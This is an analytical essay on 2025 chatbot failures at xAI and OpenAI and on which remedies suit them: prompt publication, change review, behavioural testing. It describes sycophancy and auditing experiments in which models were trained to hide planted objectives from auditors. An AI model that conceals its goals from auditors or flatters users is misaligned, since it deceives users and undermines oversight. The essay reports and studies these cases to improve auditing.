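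Illinois's incident rule probably wouldn't have covered either failure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions closely follow those in California and New York. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says OpenAI has endorsed this common approach as the basis for a national standard. A federal law built on the same definitions probably wouldn't cover either incident.

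### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, xAI and other AI companies about chatbots that are sycophantic or encourage users' delusions. They asked the companies to test for such answers before release, allow independent audits, and notify users who might have been exposed to harmful ones.

If OpenAI had followed these requests in April 2025, it would have had to test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy before launching it, and might have had to contact users afterwards. The requests fit Grok's May edit less well, because that edit wasn't sycophantic.

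The letter didn't create any new legal duties. The attorneys general can enforce their states' existing consumer protection laws, but they would have to show that a company had broken one of those laws, not just that it had ignored the letter.

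## Do deliberate edits and training drift need different remedies?

xAI answered Grok's May failure mainly by publishing its prompts, and OpenAI answered the GPT-4o failure mainly by promising new tests. It is tempting to generalize and say that deliberate manipulation calls for disclosure, while training drift calls for evaluation. The matching argument runs like this:

1. Someone intended what Grok did in May, and nobody intended GPT-4o's flattery.
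2. A person who manipulates a chatbot on purpose leaves instructions that others can read, while drift shows only in the chatbot's behaviour.
3. A remedy works only where the evidence is.
4. Companies should therefore disclose their instructions to guard against manipulation, and evaluate behaviour to guard against drift.

A government that accepted this argument might require companies to publish their prompts and then consider political manipulation dealt with.

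### The case for matching

The argument fits several of the 2025 incidents well. Anyone who read February's instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump would have understood it at once, but to find it by testing, someone would have had to think of asking Grok about misinformation. In April, ChatGPT's prompt contained nothing about the new reward signal, but a few hundred questions about bad plans would probably have exposed the flattery. AI Futures Project argues that hasty manipulation will continue to go into the prompt because training is too slow for an impulsive executive.

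Fear of exposure might stop an employee from adding a political instruction, but it can't stop a reward signal from having side effects that nobody foresaw. Pre-release tests are less reliable against deliberate edits than against drift, because someone who wants to slant a chatbot and knows the test questions can word the instruction so that the chatbot still answers them normally.

A manipulative instruction does no harm until it changes a chatbot's answers, so there is evidence of it in the chatbot's behaviour as well as in the prompt. Users discovered the May edit from Grok's replies about baseball, before anyone outside xAI had read it. Even if a remedy works only where there is evidence of the failure, testing the chatbot's behaviour can therefore find manipulation as well as drift, although the tests may need the right questions. Reading the prompt can reveal only what somebody wrote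 there, so it can't detect drift from training.

### Intent and location

The claim that manipulation leaves readable instructions conflates whether anyone wanted the effect with where its cause is. Separating these questions gives four cases.

| | Cause in the prompt | Cause in the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody wanted the effect | Grok, May 2025: an instruction to promote a claim about South Africa | A bias that a developer trains in on purpose |
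| Nobody wanted the effect | Grok, July 2025: old instructions led to praise for Hitler | GPT-4o, April 2025: a new mix of rewards led to flattery |

The argument for matching remedies to failures covers only Grok in May and GPT-4o in April. Grok's July failure came from written instructions, but xAI didn't intend for Grok to call itself MechaHitler. A complete public prompt would have shown readers the instruction to reply like a human and reflect the tone of a post, but few of them would have predicted the result. xAI had to test Grok's behaviour to find out which lines were responsible.

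The remaining case is deliberate bias in the weights. Companies already train their models towards chosen values, and could add a political preference with the same tools. None of the 2025 incidents is a confirmed example, but Musk complained after the July failure that he couldn't solve Grok's problems through the system prompt, and an owner who believes that has a reason to turn to training.

Nobody can read such a bias in the weights, so the matching argument would depend on developers never trying to plant one. Researchers have instead planted biases themselves and measured how often auditors find them.

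### Searching for a planted objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the results of an "auditing game". One group trained a model with the secret objective of exploiting known biases in reward models, and other groups tried to discover that objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the first group also trained the model not to reveal it. The auditors' methods included behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model.

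*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. Of the four teams, that one was in the position closest to an outsider studying Grok or ChatGPT.

One failed team isn't much evidence, and people can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, got round this by using AI agents as auditors. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to stick to its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability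 tools and a search of the training data were again key to success. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Anthropic got much better results when a researcher named the behaviour in advance and a second agent built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap matches OpenAI's experience in April 2025, in that a test for flattery is fairly easy to build once someone has decided to look for it.

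The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* are closer to the 2025 failures. They include flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and expressing scepticism about AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. For each behaviour, they made four versions:

- Two of them learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents that described a model behaving that way.
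- The researchers then taught every version to hide the behaviour. Half learned only from examples of answers that revealed nothing. The other half also learned from examples of confessions to avoid.

That makes 56 models. An AI agent investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, because a regulator given ten accusations, at most one of them correct, would still have to do a lot of work to find out which, if any, was true.

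| Investigation | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Average across tools, hardest models to audit | 22.2% |

The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had also been trained to avoid confessing. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These averages hide large differences between behaviours. Flattery appeared in the models' everyday answers, so agents found it reliably just by chatting. But they identified the habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 chat investigations. Scepticism about AI regulation came up only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Even in a version that was relatively easy to audit, agents found it in 1 of 16 investigations using ordinary chat, and in 15 of 16 using the best tools.

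Looking inside the models helped less here than it had in Anthropic's earlier game. The best tool had a second model write many openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the conversation format. Another effective tool supplied the first words of the target's answer. Users of ChatGPT or of Grok's bot on X can do neither, so even an auditor who doesn't need the weights may need more access than the public has.

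Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, because narrow training leaves clear traces inside a model. If so, an audit could catch a deliberate bias but miss an accidental one. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough that users noticed it within a day, but a subtler drift might go unnoticed.

Auditors can also find biases that nobody planted. *Distill to Detect* (2026) presents a way to make a hidden preference surface more consistently. An automated auditor using it recovered a planted preference in 28 of 30 audits, even after further training that raised the model's score on a maths test from 68.5% to 78.5%. In about a quarter of open-ended audit sessions, however, the auditor reported that the model favoured nuclear energy, which the researchers had never taught it. If each session independently has a 25% chance of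 producing this report, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The nuclear preference may have been a harmless tendency of the model or a product of particular conversations. An outsider who publicized every positive result would be very likely to accuse a company of planting a preference it had not planted.

These experiments seriously weaken the claim that deliberate manipulation always leaves readable instructions. They also change what disclosure should include, since seeing the training data helped the auditors and a published system prompt wouldn't have.

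### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether anyone intended a behaviour. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users found that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. When he asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views.

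In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported and requested a one-word answer. Its displayed reasoning included a statement that it had no personal opinions. It then searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, and answered "Israel". Grok ran similar searches when TechCrunch asked about abortion and US immigration. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a comment from the model: "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

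Neither the prompt Willison extracted nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk, although it looked as though someone at xAI had told Grok to follow his views. The prompt included an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred whose opinion to look for from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI.

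Willison's other observations support this. When he asked who "one" should support, instead of who "you" support, Grok ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments. In another user's test, Grok looked up its own previously reported positions and answered "Palestine". A standing instruction to agree with Musk would not readily explain either result. Willison thought there was "a good chance" that the behaviour was unintended.

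xAI gave much the same explanation and changed the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company considered it wrong for a truth-seeking AI to refer to Musk's opinions. Even so, xAI is the only source that knows how it trained Grok 4. It might have rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, on purpose or by accident, and the prompt wouldn't show it. There is no evidence that it did, but outsiders can't rule it out.

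If the choice of remedy depended on intent, xAI's critics would first have had to establish whether someone planned Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's views, and they had no way to do that. A test of the model's behavior doesn't require knowing intent. Before release, xAI could have asked Grok 4 a hundred contested questions and counted how many of its searches named Musk. A high count would have been a reason to delay the launch whether or not anyone had planned the behavior. The extracted system prompt was also useful, because it made it less likely that an instruction in the prompt caused the searches.

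### A risk OpenAI knew about

Calling the GPT-4o update's sycophancy unintended is also too simple. OpenAI's managers chose to reward the model for pleasing users and then to trust users' approval over their own testers' doubts. They didn't intend to make the model sycophantic, but people inside the company already knew about the risk.

Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote her on the practice in general, so her remark isn't evidence about this update. But it does show that dividing failures into intended and unintended leaves out cases where a company knows an outcome it dislikes might happen and goes ahead because it wants something else more.

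In such a case, another test may not be enough unless it is launch-blocking.

Disclosure could have helped here, even though the fault came from training. If OpenAI had published a note with the update saying that it had begun rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings, and that some testers found the model too eager to validate users, reporters and researchers would have known what to look for on the first day. Managers might also have taken the testers' objection more seriously if they had expected it to be published.

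### Whether the company approved the change

Intent and location still leave out authorization, that is, whether the people responsible for the chatbot had approved the change.

| Change in 2025 | Did somebody want the effect? | Did the company approve the change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's South Africa instruction, May | Apparently, though perhaps not in replies about baseball | No, according to xAI |
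| Grok's line about "politically incorrect" claims, July | Yes, if the effect is blunter political answers | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, April | No | Yes |

Change review protects a company against edits it hasn't approved, so it would have let through July's line about politically incorrect claims.

Disclosure is also a doubtful remedy for the unauthorized May edit, even though that edit is the standard case for disclosure under the matching argument. Whoever made it had bypassed review and would probably not have updated the public copy of the prompt. Publishing prompts is more useful against edits that a company approves, since the company will include those in the public file. xAI's new policy therefore suited the political edits of July better than the May edit that prompted it.

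It can be unclear whether a change was approved. If a company's owner orders an engineer to skip the review and change the prompt immediately, the owner has approved the change but broken the company's procedure. Requiring a second approver for every change, including the owner's, would remove the ambiguity, though the owner could also abolish that rule.

### The South Africa instruction as a training change

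To see whether the intent behind a change matters more than where it is made, suppose that whoever wrote the May instruction had changed Grok's training instead of its system prompt. Over several months, they added a few more examples to the post-training data in which the assistant treats "white genocide" as a fact.

Publishing the system prompt would not reveal a deliberate change made through training examples. A published specification wouldn't reveal it either, unless the person who made the change stated its aim there. A change review that covered training data might catch the examples, but the reviewer would have to find a few among thousands, and each might look like an ordinary answer to a political question.

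Clumsy training might have made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations, and users would have noticed as quickly as they did in May. With more careful training, Grok would mention the claim only when someone asked about South Africa, so a test that looked for political remarks in replies about sport would find nothing.

General political tests could miss it too. If 4 of 400 questions concern South Africa and the training changes all four answers, the overall result moves by one percentage point. Asking fifty questions about South Africa before and after the training would make the change hard to overlook. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) proposes a suitable method, which looks for statistical shifts in a model's answers to many prompts on one topic and doesn't require access to the model's internals. But the auditor has to choose the topic. Musk's posts would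 have been a good guide in this case, while a less public obsession would be harder to anticipate.

Testers also have to consider who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the questioner said about themselves. With no stated identity, all six models leaned left. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved to the right of centre.

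A political test partly measures sycophancy, because an update that made a model more sycophantic could shift its apparent politics even if nobody had given it a political instruction. A test could also miss a problem, because a model that encourages believers in "white genocide" might give sceptical answers to a tester whose questions sound sceptical. Testers would need to ask the same questions while posing as several kinds of user.

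Behavioural evaluation is therefore the best remedy for the trained version, as long as it covers the subject and compares results with an old baseline. An employee who had seen the training examples could also expose it, which is one reason the AI Futures Project emphasises protecting whistleblowers.

### GPT-4o's flattery as a prompt edit

Suppose OpenAI had left GPT-4o's training alone and instead added a line to ChatGPT's system prompt telling it to praise users' ideas. If OpenAI had been publishing its prompts, readers would probably have noticed the line within a day or two and could have traced the flattery to it.

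Blunt wording makes a harmful line too easy to spot. Someone who wanted a friendlier chatbot might have written a line about being encouraging, and many readers would have approved. Readers can miss the harm in a line like that, just as some blamed the wrong line after the real April failure.

Behavioural evaluation would catch either wording. The same questions about bad plans would work, but OpenAI would have to include the production prompt in the test, because the model would show no problem without the added line.

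| Remedy | South Africa instruction moved into training | Flattery moved into the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt publication | Misses it | Catches a blunt instruction; may miss a mild one |
| Change review | Needs to cover training data | Catches the line if nobody has approved it |
| Behavioural evaluation | Catches it with questions on South Africa and an old baseline | Catches it if the test includes the production prompt |
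| Rollback | Slower, and the company has to work out which version predates the bias | Fast |

Publishing system prompts works better as a remedy for Grok's South Africa claim if the cause is in the prompt than if it is in training, even when the intention behind the claim is the same. Behavioural evaluation can detect both that claim and GPT-4o's sycophancy, whether the cause is in the prompt or in training, but each fault needs different test questions.

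### If the company wants the result

A more pessimistic objection is that neither disclosure nor testing restrains a company that wants the behaviour. xAI can publish a slanted prompt and keep using it, and OpenAI can write its own sycophancy test, choose the pass mark, and still launch a model that fails it.

OpenAI's later conduct gives the objection some weight. Some users complained that GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, felt colder. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The pressure that had favoured the April update was still there six months after the rollback, though this doesn't show that OpenAI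 loosened its sycophancy tests.

xAI simply withheld its test results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, notes that the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The company didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed.

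But disclosure and tests don't have to bind a company directly, because they let other people put pressure on it. After Howard published his finding that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views, others repeated the test. Within days xAI had called the behaviour wrong and changed the prompt, though it had no legal duty to do either. Marks, the Anthropic researcher behind the auditing game, also cited the searches when he publicly called xAI's failure to publish a safety report "reckless". He worked for a competitor, but anyone could check the behaviour he cited.

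Outsiders can also run tests that a company might prefer to avoid. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment evaluations on the other's public models and published the findings. Neither company could choose only the questions its own models did well on. But the exercise was voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could decline to take part.

How much exposure hurts a company depends on who its customers are and what they want. xAI restored its permission for politically incorrect answers a week after removing it, and some of Grok's audience on X presumably liked the change. People who enjoy flattery may keep using a chatbot even after a newspaper reports that it flatters them. Business customers have more to lose from a chatbot that expresses its owner's politics, which may be why xAI offered them a version of Grok without the political instructions.
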